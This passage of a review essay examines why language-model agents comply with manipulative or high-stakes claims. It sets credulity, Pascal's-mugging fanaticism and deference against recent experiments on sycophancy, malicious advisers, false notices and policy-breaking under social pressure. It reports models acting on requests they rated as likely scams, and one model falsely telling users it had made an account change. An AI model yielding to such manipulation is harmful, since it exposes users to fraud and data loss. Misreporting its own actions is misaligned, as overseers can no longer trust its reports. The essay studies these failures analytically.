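If no prior is fully satisfactory, an alternative is to change the decision rule so that it stops trading tiny probabilities against vast payoffs. Beckstead and Thomas show why this is hard to do without creating other problems. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the payoff by ten and cut the chance of getting it by 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is below 1 in 10²¹, so its holder almost certainly dies that night.

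Each swap looks like a good deal, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how good such gambles are must have at least one of three defects:

- It is reckless, meaning that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite payoff at that probability is better. This is nearly the same as Wilkinson's Fanaticism.
- It is timid, meaning that in some cases no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight drop in its probability.
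- It is non-transitive, meaning that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof follows the devil's steps. If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff makes up for any slight drop in probability, so a chain of improvements leads from certainty down to any probability above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the end of the chain is better than the start, so the theory is reckless. An agent that keeps the file shut at a credence of one in a billion, whatever number the sender writes, must therefore be timid or non-transitive.

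Timid theories have problems too. Suppose a raffle offers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might say that if the chance fell to 9.9%, no number of lives saved would make the raffle better than the original. Now suppose the chance of winning stays at 10%, but a win saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise. That is surely an improvement, since at worst it saves one life fewer. A thousand such changes, each multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller, would leave a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and no chance of saving anyone otherwise. Each change is an improvement, so the final raffle should be better than the original, which contradicts the timid theory.

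The most natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value, but this can make the value of an act depend on events far away. If enough good things happened long ago in remote galaxies, total value might already be near its limit, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people would then have only trivial value. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get, because further years of suffering do not seem to matter less as they accumulate. Their doubt is relevant to high-stakes claims because most of those claims concern harm.

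But recklessness is no easier to accept. They argue that reckless theories prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite one. A sender could then claim an infinite payoff instead of a very large finite one.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel answered them in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He argues that decision theory is a tool people can set aside without being irrational, as humans have done for most of their history, and that it breaks when values are huge. This fairly describes how sensible people treat muggers. But an agent would still need a way to tell when to set the tool aside, and the devil's sequence has no obvious place to stop.

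### Accepting Fanaticism and refusing the mugger

Some philosophers conclude that Fanaticism is the least bad option. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that the intuitions against it cannot be maintained in full generality. Wilkinson doubts that those intuitions deserve much weight, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. They were clearly mistaken, but their error is weak evidence that ignoring a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ is also a mistake.

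He also points out that maximising expected value works well as a policy for many agents making many decisions, since even very long shots will sometimes succeed if enough people take them. This averaging needs gambles with independent outcomes, so a language model doesn't get it merely by running in millions of conversations. Gambles on whether anyone has powers from outside the universe all depend on the same fact, and if nobody has them, a million agents who pay will all lose.

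Wilkinson's defence of Fanaticism does not commit him to paying the mugger. He would accept Pascal's wager where the stakes are moral, but he thinks an expected-value maximiser can probably avoid the mugging. The mugging depends on another agent acting strategically to get something, so refusing might be correct under a rule that accounts more fully for such interactions. He calls this speculation and offers no concrete proposal.

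One option is to choose a policy for all such encounters instead of judging each one separately. Casper describes a blackmailer who knows everything and never lies. The blackmailer tells an agent that either it will send $100 or it has a lesion that will harm it later, but not both. An agent that chooses the act that would be the best news will pay, because paying would mean it has no lesion. Casper holds that the agent should refuse, because the best policy would not leave it open to this kind of extortion.

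A policy of refusal makes most sense against threats. If the mugger will hurt people only because threats work, he has no reason to threaten anyone when the agent is known never to pay. The hospital message is a warning about patients who are supposedly dying already, whatever the agent's policy. Refusing may discourage liars, but it doesn't help the patients if the message is true. If a warning concerned a trillion lives, an agent that accepts Fanaticism would still have to weigh the benefit of discouraging lies against a small chance of an enormous loss, and that chance could easily outweigh the benefit.

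### What Fanaticism predicts

A fanatical agent can say that a claim is almost certainly false and comply anyway. If its credence stays fixed, it should switch from refusing to complying once the claimed number of lives passes a threshold. For the hospital agent, the threshold is 0.05 divided by its credence. At a credence of one in a million, it should refuse to act on a claim of 3,000 lives and comply with a claim of three million. If opening the file did ten times as much harm, the threshold should be ten times higher.

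If the decision rule is at fault, the model's reasoning should also show it multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss. A written explanation such as "this is probably a lie, but the expected loss from refusing is too great" would be good but not conclusive evidence, because the model may have written a justification that played no part in its choice, or copied the calculation from the message.

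Another test is to give the agent a competing message. Suppose a second stranger claims that opening the file will kill ten trillion people, and the agent finds both strangers equally credible. A fanatical agent should then refuse to open it. An agent that gave in to the first message because of its urgent tone might not change its mind. Fanaticism also implies that an agent should act on vast, unlikely stakes that it thinks of for itself. If it weighs such stakes only when a message supplies them, it is not applying the rule consistently.

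If the agent's response did not rise with the claimed number, the result would be harder to interpret. An agent whose credence in the claim shrinks in proportion as the claimed number grows would respond equally to a thousand lives and a googolplex, even if it accepted Fanaticism. Experimenters therefore need to measure or fix the agent's credence at each number. Even then, tests can show only that the agent accepted the trade at the lowest probability tried, not that it would accept it at every probability above zero.

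### Are language models expected-value maximisers?

This explanation may be wrong because language models may not follow an expected-value rule at all. They learn to predict text, and further training rewards some responses over others. Neither process requires a model to assign utilities to every possible outcome and add them up. A model might prefer the gamble when a choice is worded one way and the sure thing when it is worded another, as people often do, and then no single rule would describe its choices.

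Casper agrees that there is no inherent reason to expect advanced AI systems to follow one coherent decision theory everywhere. But he argues that one can model a system as following a theory in any particular domain where it acts consistently with that theory. The fanaticism explanation therefore requires only that models multiply probabilities by payoffs when a message presents a huge payoff, whatever they do the rest of the time. Casper also hypothesizes more broadly that even a highly capable system may have lasting weaknesses that cause obviously bad decisions in rare situations but hardly affect its ordinary work. Multiplying tiny probabilities by vast payoffs could be one such weakness, because ordinary tasks would seldom reveal it.

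A more ambitious reply is that models will come closer to maximising expected value as they become more capable. A trader can profit from an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so developers have reason to train such inconsistencies away. Whether this is happening is an empirical question that arguments about ideal agents can't settle. Even if it is, consistency alone does not produce Fanaticism, because an agent that maximises the expectation of a bounded utility function is consistent but not fanatical.

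A model would also have to place no upper limit on the value of saving more lives. It might learn this from its training data, where the view that saving twice as many lives is twice as good is common. But if it also gave some probability to every computable possibility and cared only about what it perceived, then by de Blanc's theorem it would have no usable expected values to maximise. To act at all, it would have to ignore some possibilities or limit how much any outcome could count.

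## The case that models comply without believing or calculating

Credulity and fanaticism can explain compliance only if a model's estimates guide what it does. Neither explains why a hospital agent would open the file for three patients while accepting that only one unlock message in 200 is genuine. The agent may simply have a habit, learned in training, of going along with what people tell it.

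This is deference, which means following what one is told without acting on one's own estimate of its truth or value. People do it too. A new clerk might hand over a file because the caller sounded sure, then tell a colleague that the caller's story was probably false. Correcting the clerk's estimate would change little, because the estimate played no part in the decision.

### Following advice that the model rates as harmful

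The most direct evidence comes from *Under the Influence*, which tested six frontier models as agents in three environments. In web navigation, the agent followed links between sites to find a download of a video game without hitting a virus. In online shopping, it looked for the best deal among listings that included a scam. In code merging, it chose one of four proposed changes to a program, only one of which safely fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, played an adviser who knew the right answer and sent a suggestion at every step, with instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it.

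Malicious advice cut the agents' average success rate by 40.6 percentage points. The experimenters also had the models rate the adviser's recommended action from −1 (completely against the task's objective) to 1 (the best possible progress). On average, the models rated malicious advice −0.473 and helpful advice +0.537, and all six could tell the two apart.

| Environment | Tasks | Success without advice | With malicious advice | With helpful advice | Rating of malicious advice | Rating of helpful advice |
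|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 4 | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% | −0.619 | +0.049 |
| Online shopping | 10 | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% | −0.477 | +0.645 |
| Code merging | 10 | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% | −0.323 | +0.917 |
| Average | | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% | −0.473 | +0.537 |

Neither main explanation predicts that a model would follow advice it rated negatively. A credulous agent follows bad advice because it thinks the advice is good, so it should rate the advice positively. A fanatical agent follows doubtful advice because a large possible payoff makes the expected value positive. The rating is an estimate of expected value, so this agent should also rate the advice positively.

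*Under the Influence* nevertheless attributes the failures to "naive trust". It holds that the models can evaluate advice but don't when they act, perhaps because training rewarded them for satisfying requests. It cites two remedies as evidence. A reminder that the adviser might be manipulative recovered 18.1 of the lost points, and a software wrapper that made choices depend on separate ratings recovered 36.4. Trust in this sense means not checking the advice, which is closer to deference than to credulity. The reminder's effect is consistent with either, since it could have lowered a credulous agent's confidence in the adviser or prompted a deferential agent to start using its own judgement.

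The experiment was small. Claude Opus 4.8's success in web navigation fell from 75% to zero, but on only four tasks. The ratings are also averages, so the agents may have gone wrong mainly in the minority of cases where they overrated the advice, which would be ordinary credulity. A model might also rate an action lower when asked about it directly than when it meets a persuasive argument in the middle of a task. The adviser did argue its case, in one example recommending a classic car by stressing that it cost half as much as its rivals. But it never claimed that anything vast was at stake, so the experiment shows at most that a model's choice can contradict its stated estimate.

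### Missing estimates and unused ones

An estimate can fail to guide a model's action in two ways, and there is evidence of both. The model may not form the estimate when it acts, or it may form the estimate and then do something else.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source sometimes backed its number with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error some fifty times too narrow for the sample. When the models reviewed that claim by itself, they identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat, they mostly let it pass. When the source was the only dissenter, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did, averaged over three subjects. (In one of those subjects, marketing, the models rarely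 found the flaw even in isolation, so they had little ability to use.)

The researchers then looked inside two of the models for a signal that separated valid statistics from impossible ones. The signal was clear when a claim stood alone but fell to chance when the models were combining sources. In that setting, the models seem to have missed the error rather than detected and ignored it. When the researchers asked which source was most credible, the models chose the one with the impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time. This looks like credulity, even though the same models could have caught the error.

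In the customer example, though, the models did question the impossible statistic in their written reasoning in 12% to 29% of cases. They still endorsed the source in between half and three-quarters of those cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Something seems off" about an analyst's suspiciously precise figure of 49%, but still settled on 52–55%, more than four-fifths of the way from the other sources' 82% to the analyst's number. An analyst who misreports a margin of error may still have a useful estimate, but it hardly deserves that much weight.

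Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, found a similar gap in three open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect and alter. In one prompt, they asked a model whether to allow or block an action that broke a stated policy. In another, they offered the same action as one of several possible next steps. The models sometimes judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it.

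The models still had the relevant information when they chose an action. A simple classifier trained on their internal states during judging could also pick out unsafe actions from their internal states during choosing, scoring between 0.756 and 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues then altered the internal states to push the judgement towards "block". This reliably changed the judgement, but at the standard strength it moved the preference for the action only 1% to 4% as much as an alteration aimed at the action itself did.

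However, in the Mistral model, an alteration that flipped the written verdict from "allow" to "block", or the reverse, strongly shifted the choice. So a model's written verdict may guide its choice even if the internal state behind the verdict does not. Nobody was pressuring the models in these scenarios, which suggests that a model's actions can differ from its judgement without any persuasion.

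### Pressure without information

If models comply out of habit, social pressure should raise compliance even when it carries no information about what is true or what is at stake. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports on 126,000 conversations with three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Half included a type of social-influence cue known to work on people, and the other half used a matched prompt without it. The cues raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

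Some cues carry information. A request from an expert, for example, is a little more likely to be legitimate, but praise for the model is no evidence that a request is safe or important. The models sometimes identified the tactic in their written reasoning, yet the cues still worked overall. Meincke and colleagues don't claim to know why, but they think the most likely reason is that models learn from human writing how people respond to such cues, and that later training rewards them for being polite and cooperative. Models resemble people only partly, since Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that another classic influence technique worked on some model families and backfired on others.

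The fanaticism explanation also has a problem, because it requires the value a model places on outcomes to drive its behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether this happens. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries. Their choices were consistent enough for a fitted ranking to predict new ones about 94% of the time. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

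Blind judges preferred the entry written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than having nothing at stake. The models were capable of doing better, because entries written after a direct exhortation to perform well won 76.8% of the time. A model that chose its effort by multiplying probabilities by values should have tried harder for outcomes it ranked highly. Since the exhortation improved the writing and the incentives did not, a high-stakes claim might also work through its insistent tone rather than the number of lives it mentions.

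This evidence against calculation is suggestive but indirect. The models may have doubted that the sponsor existed, and writing a better essay is different from crossing a limit. Consequences also had some effect, since attaching a harmful outcome to success made the writing worse. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences were consistent with what they refused to do. Yielding means giving up a refusal, so stakes may matter more for yielding than for essay quality.

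### Going along with a premise

Research on conversation suggests why such a habit might exist. When a friend says "my sister is picking me up at six", a listener who didn't know about the sister adds her existence to what both people take for granted. Linguists and philosophers call this accommodation. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) traces the idea to the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. People could hardly talk if they stopped to verify every such assumption.

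*Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) applies the idea to language models to explain why they fail to challenge harmful beliefs. On such an account, a model that leaves a false belief unchallenged is doing what cooperative listeners usually do, but without the vigilance that helps people recognize when to stop. The unlock request could work this way, since a speaker who says "Open the file before the three patients get any worse" requests an action while taking the patients' existence for granted.

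People can check whether they share a speaker's assumptions in ways such as asking a question or saying that something is news to them. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites a comparison in which language models were 77.5% less likely than people to do this. The paper argues that a model should point out an assumption it can't verify instead of silently accepting it.

Going along with a premise doesn't require believing it. A speechwriter can work from a client's premises without sharing them, and a model doesn't have to believe in ghosts to write a story about a haunted house. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far models adapt to users' beliefs, distinguishes deference from simply carrying out a task. When users give instructions, it counts only cases where the model should clearly question the premise, for example because something important depends on an accurate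 answer. The unlock request is such a case.

If accommodation explains why models yield, a claim should work better when it is presupposed in the message than when it is presented for the agent to assess. An agent that assessed whether three patients were dying might well reject the claim.

### Is deference just credulity in action?

If every act of compliance proves belief, no evidence could count against the credulity explanation. A defender can argue for that standard by saying that people show what they believe by what they do, so an agent that opens the file has treated the story as true, whatever probability it gives when asked. But the word "credulity" would then stop being useful to an engineer, who needs to know whether correcting the agent's credence would change what it does.

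A better argument is that models yield more readily when the evidence looks stronger. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took multiple-choice questions that four frontier models had answered correctly and added a statement endorsing a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt gave the statement's source a better track record. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers sided with the source more often than with the user.

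The researchers also varied who would see the answer. The models followed the user's false belief about as often when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would, so they don't seem to have been seeking the user's approval. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models treat a user's word as evidence and give it too much weight, which is credulity. As further support, they found that setting 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero in two small open-weight models made the models agree less with mistaken users. It also made them less responsive to correct information from reliable sources, although the researchers had not chosen the weights for that effect.

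This is good evidence that credulity explains much of why models give way on questions of fact, but it is weaker evidence about agents. A habit of deference could also depend on the source, because models learn from text in which people defer to experts more than to strangers. Deference doesn't have to be an attempt to win approval, so it could persist when the user isn't watching. These models also only had to give an answer, while the unlock request asks for an action. The findings of Chen and colleagues suggest that a model's judgement can lose its influence when the model has to act.

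Experiments on agents don't settle the matter either. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added plausible but wrong suggestions to tasks from six benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on one set of computer tasks fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. The suggestions were only opinions, and in most of the benchmarks the agents had tools to check them. An agent would fail this way whether it believed a wrong suggestion or followed it without forming a view.

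Research on models' internal workings is also mixed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a study by Wang and colleagues which found that, late in their processing, models override learned knowledge to agree with the user, which sounds like deference. It also describes work by Atwell and colleagues in which models shifted too far towards users' beliefs, which sounds like credulity. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) favours the idea that models suppress an answer they know to be right, but only as a hypothesis.

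Both may happen. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed kinds of undue agreement with users. They produced such similar text that a classifier given only the text was right 57.8% of the time, but from the fourteenth layer onward the models' internal states differed enough to separate them perfectly. An agent's text may therefore not be enough to tell why it complied.

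### Telling the two apart

Just before the hospital agent acts, experimenters could ask it, in the same conversation, how likely it thinks the claim is to be true. They could also tell it what share of such messages turn out to be genuine, and vary that share between runs. A credulous agent should open the file less often as the share falls, while a purely deferential agent should open it just as often.

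They could also separate the claim from the request. In one version, the agent finds the claim in a log, and nobody asks it to do anything. An agent that believes three patients are about to die has reason to alert a clinician, whereas a deferential agent has no request to comply with. In another version, someone firmly asks for the file but gives no reason. A deferential agent may comply, but a credulous one should refuse because it has been given no claim to believe.

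Beliefs also affect more than one action. An agent that believed patients were dying might page the doctor on call, mention the emergency in its notes for the next shift, or ask afterwards whether they had survived. If it just opened the file and went back to scheduling appointments, it would look much more like an agent that was only following instructions.

All of these tests assume that the agent has a reasonably stable estimate. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that language-model agents are stable in this way. The underlying model keeps no memory between calls unless someone feeds earlier text back in, it can answer the same question differently each time, and small changes of wording can change its answer a great deal. An agent might give the claim a probability of 0.005 under one phrasing and 0.6 under another, and it would be hard to say which was its own estimate.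 Experimenters would have to repeat each test with many wordings. If the agent's stated credence varied widely across wordings while its rate of compliance stayed the same, that would suggest that the credence was not what made it comply.

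## Can models tell honest claims from manipulative ones?

Suppose a desperate nurse and a thief each ask the hospital agent to unlock a file, and it does so for both. If the agent could not tell them apart, the fault is in its beliefs, as the credulity explanation holds. But if it could tell and unlocked the file for the thief anyway, the fault is in its decision rule or in a habit of deference.

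To test whether an agent can tell honest claims from manipulative ones, one has to compare how it treats people who are right with how it treats people who are wrong. Counting only how often it gives in to liars isn't enough, because an agent that refuses everybody scores perfectly but also turns away a nurse whose claim is true.

### Discrimination and readiness to concede

Basta and colleagues used signal detection theory to study what language models do when a user disputes their answers. The theory separately measures how well an observer can tell a signal from noise and how much evidence the observer needs before acting. For example, a sentry reacts to fainter sounds in wartime than in peacetime, but also raises more false alarms, because he acts on less evidence even though his hearing is no better.

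They started from two rates. H is how often the model concedes when the user is right, and F is how often it concedes when the user is wrong. The two measures are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The theory assumes that the model concedes when its conviction that the user is right passes a threshold. The strength of this conviction follows one bell curve when users are right and another when they are wrong. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Readiness to concede, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres, and a negative c means the model concedes even when its conviction is weak.

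When users simply kept repeating their own answer, Ministral 3 14B, a model from the company Mistral, conceded in 69.3% of conversations if the user was wrong and 91.7% if the user was right. Since z(0.917) is about 1.385 and z(0.693) about 0.504:

d′ ≈ 1.385 − 0.504 ≈ 0.88

c ≈ −½ × (1.385 + 0.504) ≈ −0.94

(Basta and colleagues report 0.865 and −0.934 because they first apply a small correction that keeps rates away from 0 and 1.) A d′ of 0.865 is modest. If you randomly picked one conversation where the user was right and one where the user was wrong, the model's conviction would be higher for the right user about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

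A model's threshold for conceding can change without any change in how well it distinguishes right users from wrong ones. If the same model raised its threshold to the midpoint, it would concede to only 33% of wrong users and 67% of right ones. If its current bias toward conceding became an equally strong bias against it, it would concede to 9% of wrong users and 31% of right ones. Anyone who looked only at the wrong users would mistake either change for much better judgment.

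### Seven models under pressure

Basta and colleagues tested seven models on questions in law, health, business, computer science, natural science and mathematics. Each model answered every question four times, and the researchers kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The user disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the answer or named a textbook, but never gave an argument. The textbooks were real if the user was right and invented otherwise.

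| Model | Concedes to a wrong user who disagrees | Concedes to a wrong user who cites a book | d′, disagreement | d′, citation | c, disagreement | c, citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% | 14% | 1.63 | 1.58 | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 14% | 1.64 | 1.50 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% | 78% | 0.89 | 0.32 | −0.51 | −0.93 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% | 81% | 0.85 | 0.44 | −0.56 | −1.08 |
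| Ministral 3 3B | 74% | 74% | 0.62 | 0.43 | −0.95 | −0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 97% | 0.68 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 96% | – | – | – | – |

(The disagreement columns include conversations in which the user also mentioned being a student, a manager or a regulator.)

Only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 under every kind of pressure. The Ministral models and DeepSeek stayed below 0.9. Llama conceded in at least 96% of conversations whether or not the user was right, which is too close to 100% for either measure to mean much. Size does not explain the differences, since Llama, with 70 billion parameters, conceded more often than the Ministral model with 3 billion.

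Citations made five of the seven models concede more readily: both GPT-6 models, DeepSeek and the two larger Ministral models. They also made DeepSeek and all three Ministral models worse at telling right users from wrong ones. This is the result most relevant to high-stakes claims, because a book that the agent can't open, like a story about dying patients that it can't check, looks like evidence but takes a liar no effort to invent. Right users cited real books and wrong users cited invented ones, so a model that recognised the real titles would have had an extra clue about who was right. DeepSeek still conceded slightly more often to the wrong users than to the right ones, though that gap could be chance.

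Stronger wording did little to make models concede. Human raters scored how much pressure each statement applied, and only Ministral 14B conceded more often as the scores rose. The GPT-6 models conceded less often to the stronger statements. When users escalated over several turns, models were nearly always most likely to concede on the first. These results are evidence against the idea that an insistent tone makes models yield, at least in disputes about facts.

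Afterwards the researchers asked each model whether the user's message had changed its answer. In conversations where the model had wrongly given way without a citation, five models denied the user's influence in at most 9% of cases, Ministral 14B in 16% and Ministral 8B in 31%. The human coders who checked these explanations often disagreed about them, and some models misunderstood the question. An honest admission would also reveal little about the cause, because a model that believed the user and one that merely deferred could both truthfully say that the user had changed their answer.

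Basta and colleagues then instructed three of the models to treat insistence and claimed expertise as a reason to re-check an answer, and to change it only if an argument or fact held up. When users claimed expertise, Llama's concessions fell from 97% to 11% for wrong users and from 99% to 38% for right users. GPT-6 Luna's fell from 7% to 1% for wrong users and from 61% to 32% for right users. Ministral 3B conceded to more wrong users than before, 78% instead of 62%, and to about as many right ones. The instruction mostly made Llama and GPT-6 Luna less willing to concede to anyone. Only Llama got better at telling right users from wrong ones, and part of that gain arose because its original rates were so close to 100% that its ability was hard to measure.

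### What the models could check

A model can have a good d′ on exam questions without being able to recognise an honest speaker. When the user only asked it to double-check, Ministral 14B changed 11% of its right answers and 39% of its wrong ones, a d′ of 0.91. That is slightly higher than its d′ when users kept repeating an answer, so their insistence made it much more likely to concede without improving its discrimination. Its discrimination probably came from reworking the question, or from lower confidence in the answers it had got wrong. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) also found that models gave way more often when their first answer was wrong, and suggests low confidence as the reason.

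The GPT-6 models seldom changed anything when asked only to double-check, so they did use the answer the user proposed. But they could test that answer against the question, which is often easier than finding it unaided. The hospital agent can't work out by reasoning alone whether three patients are dying in another building.

Models seem to handle bare assertions badly. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small open models the answers of six simulated peers, who gave no reasons. Models abandoned 16% of their right answers when the peers were divided, but 63% when the peers all gave the same wrong answer. Peers who all gave the right answer had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 33% to 52%. Some of this difference may arise because the questions that models first got wrong were probably harder. Models also reported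 slightly less confidence after following a unanimous group than after changing their answer when the group was divided. They can evidently adopt an answer without becoming surer of it, which looks more like deference than credulity.

### Judging the speaker

An agent that can't check a claim can still consider why someone would make it. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this. In the first experiment, two players estimated how many more blue than yellow circles an image contained. The second player then either received advice from the first or secretly saw the first player's real answer. Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their estimates further towards the answer they had spied on than towards the advice. The models also moved further when the players shared the reward than when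 the players competed.

The second experiment used a mathematical model of a rational listener. The listener assumes that a speaker chooses words to bring about whatever the speaker values, which is a mixture of two rewards:

speaker's goal = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's own reward

λ is 1 for a fully benevolent speaker and 0 for a fully selfish one. The listener infers the product's likely quality from the recommendation, and discounts praise from someone who is both selfish and well paid for it. Wu and colleagues had models rate the trustworthiness of various speakers and the appeal of their incentives, then checked whether the models' opinions of the recommended products followed from those ratings. The opinions largely did so in short, controlled scenarios about finance, property and medicine. Their correlation with the rational listener's was between 0.79 and 0.91 for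 the four leading models that answered without extended reasoning. Models trained to reason at length did worse, at 0.33 to 0.72.

The third experiment replaced the invented scenarios with 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the product names removed. The correlation fell below 0.2. Because the test compared each model with its own ratings, this means a model's view of a channel's honesty and payment hardly affected its opinion of the product. Adding a sentence that asked the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation, but only to 0.31 at most. The fit was also generally worse for longer messages. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and newer ones may do better. But the pattern is a concern for agents, because they usually encounter claims in the middle of a long, untidy record of other work.

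Judging honesty from words alone may be harder still. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Markowitz and Hancock that found truth bias rates of 67% to 99% in early language models. Truth bias is the tendency to take statements as honest whether or not they are. The bias can reverse. In *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, an AI judge did best, with 57.5% accuracy, on people describing their feelings about friends, where it leaned towards believing them. When it judged interrogations about cheating, it called more than three-quarters of the people liars. How readily it called people liars depended heavily on the setting, and it was poor at telling truth from lies even at its best.

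An agent that knows something of a speaker's past has more evidence for judging the speaker's claims. In Werewolf, a party game, villagers try to identify the wolves hidden among them, and wolves try to cast suspicion on villagers. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,224 accusations and milder suspicions from games between language models. They showed each game to other models from a villager's point of view and asked them to rate, from −3 to +3, how each message changed their suspicion of the players.

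Across 40 configurations of open models, a message from a trusted player raised suspicion of its target by 0.94 points if the speaker was a villager and by 0.96 if the speaker was a wolf. This similarity doesn't prove credulity, because an observer who already trusts a wolf has no reason to treat its accusations differently from a villager's. The mistake may lie in the earlier trust. Messages from players the models already took for wolves are a better test of credulity. When such a player really was a wolf, the message still raised suspicion of the target by 0.14 on average and lowered suspicion of the speaker by the same amount. Models with at least 30 billion parameters avoided this mistake and became more suspicious of the speaker.

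Yang and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on six leading closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When these models had no strong view of the speaker, a villager's message raised suspicion of the target by 0.35 and a wolf's by only 0.05. But messages from wolves they trusted raised it by 0.81, so someone trying to manipulate such a model might do best to earn its trust first. The sender of the unlock request hasn't earned the hospital agent's trust, but the agent also has nothing like the record of earlier play that presumably helped these models discount the wolves' messages.

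### Doubting a message and acting on it

Better detection of manipulative claims would not be enough if models ignored their own doubts. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices that asked for passwords, payments or changes to schedules and procedures. Each model first rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked the model to do what the notice said, using simulated tools. When a model had rated a notice 3 or lower, it still carried out the harmful action 27% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) to 99% (Qwen3-14B) of the time.

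Changing the models' beliefs had only a limited effect on their actions. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered credibility ratings by about one point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. A warning that some notices might be misleading helped all five models distinguish genuine notices from false ones, yet Qwen3-14B still acted on 97% of the false notices. The wording of the request mattered more. When users forwarded a notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, without naming an action, the share of distrusted notices it acted on fell from 67% to 27%, which suggests that much of the compliance was deference to the user.

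Acting on a doubtful notice can also be reasonable if a mistake would do little harm. Gemini refused every false request for passwords or payments, but acted on 48% of the notices about schedules and procedures, although it rated those 1.7 on average. An agent that weighed the harm a mistake could do might behave like this. But the requests for passwords and payments also looked more like familiar scams, so Gemini may have refused them just because it recognised the type. Rating the notices first did restrain the models somewhat, since harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points when Kanaan and colleagues left out that step.

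There is evidence of the same gap inside models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text, in twelve open models. Many of the heads that responded most strongly to false statements also responded to a user's mistaken opinion. Switching off these shared heads in one small model raised its agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts stayed at about 70%. Llama 3.3 70B also had such heads, although it conceded to nearly every wrong user in Basta and colleagues' experiments. A d′ near zero in a model's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model has no information about who is right. But Pandey's method needs a fact the model already knows, such as the capital of Australia, and no model has stored facts about tonight's patients.

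A model can also change its answers under pressure and still follow a rule. In their second study, Basta and colleagues had the same seven models work as customer-support agents. The policy allowed an agent to change an account's email address only if a system message reported that the user had passed verification. Users without valid verification claimed authority, cited sources, said others agreed or repeated the request. Five models, including Llama, never made the change in 960 such conversations each, and still served at least 98% of verified users.

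The smallest Ministral model broke the policy in 36% of the conversations where an unverified user claimed authority, but in at most 5% under any other kind of pressure. Ministral 8B rarely broke it, but refused half of the verified users and falsely told another fifth that it had made a change.

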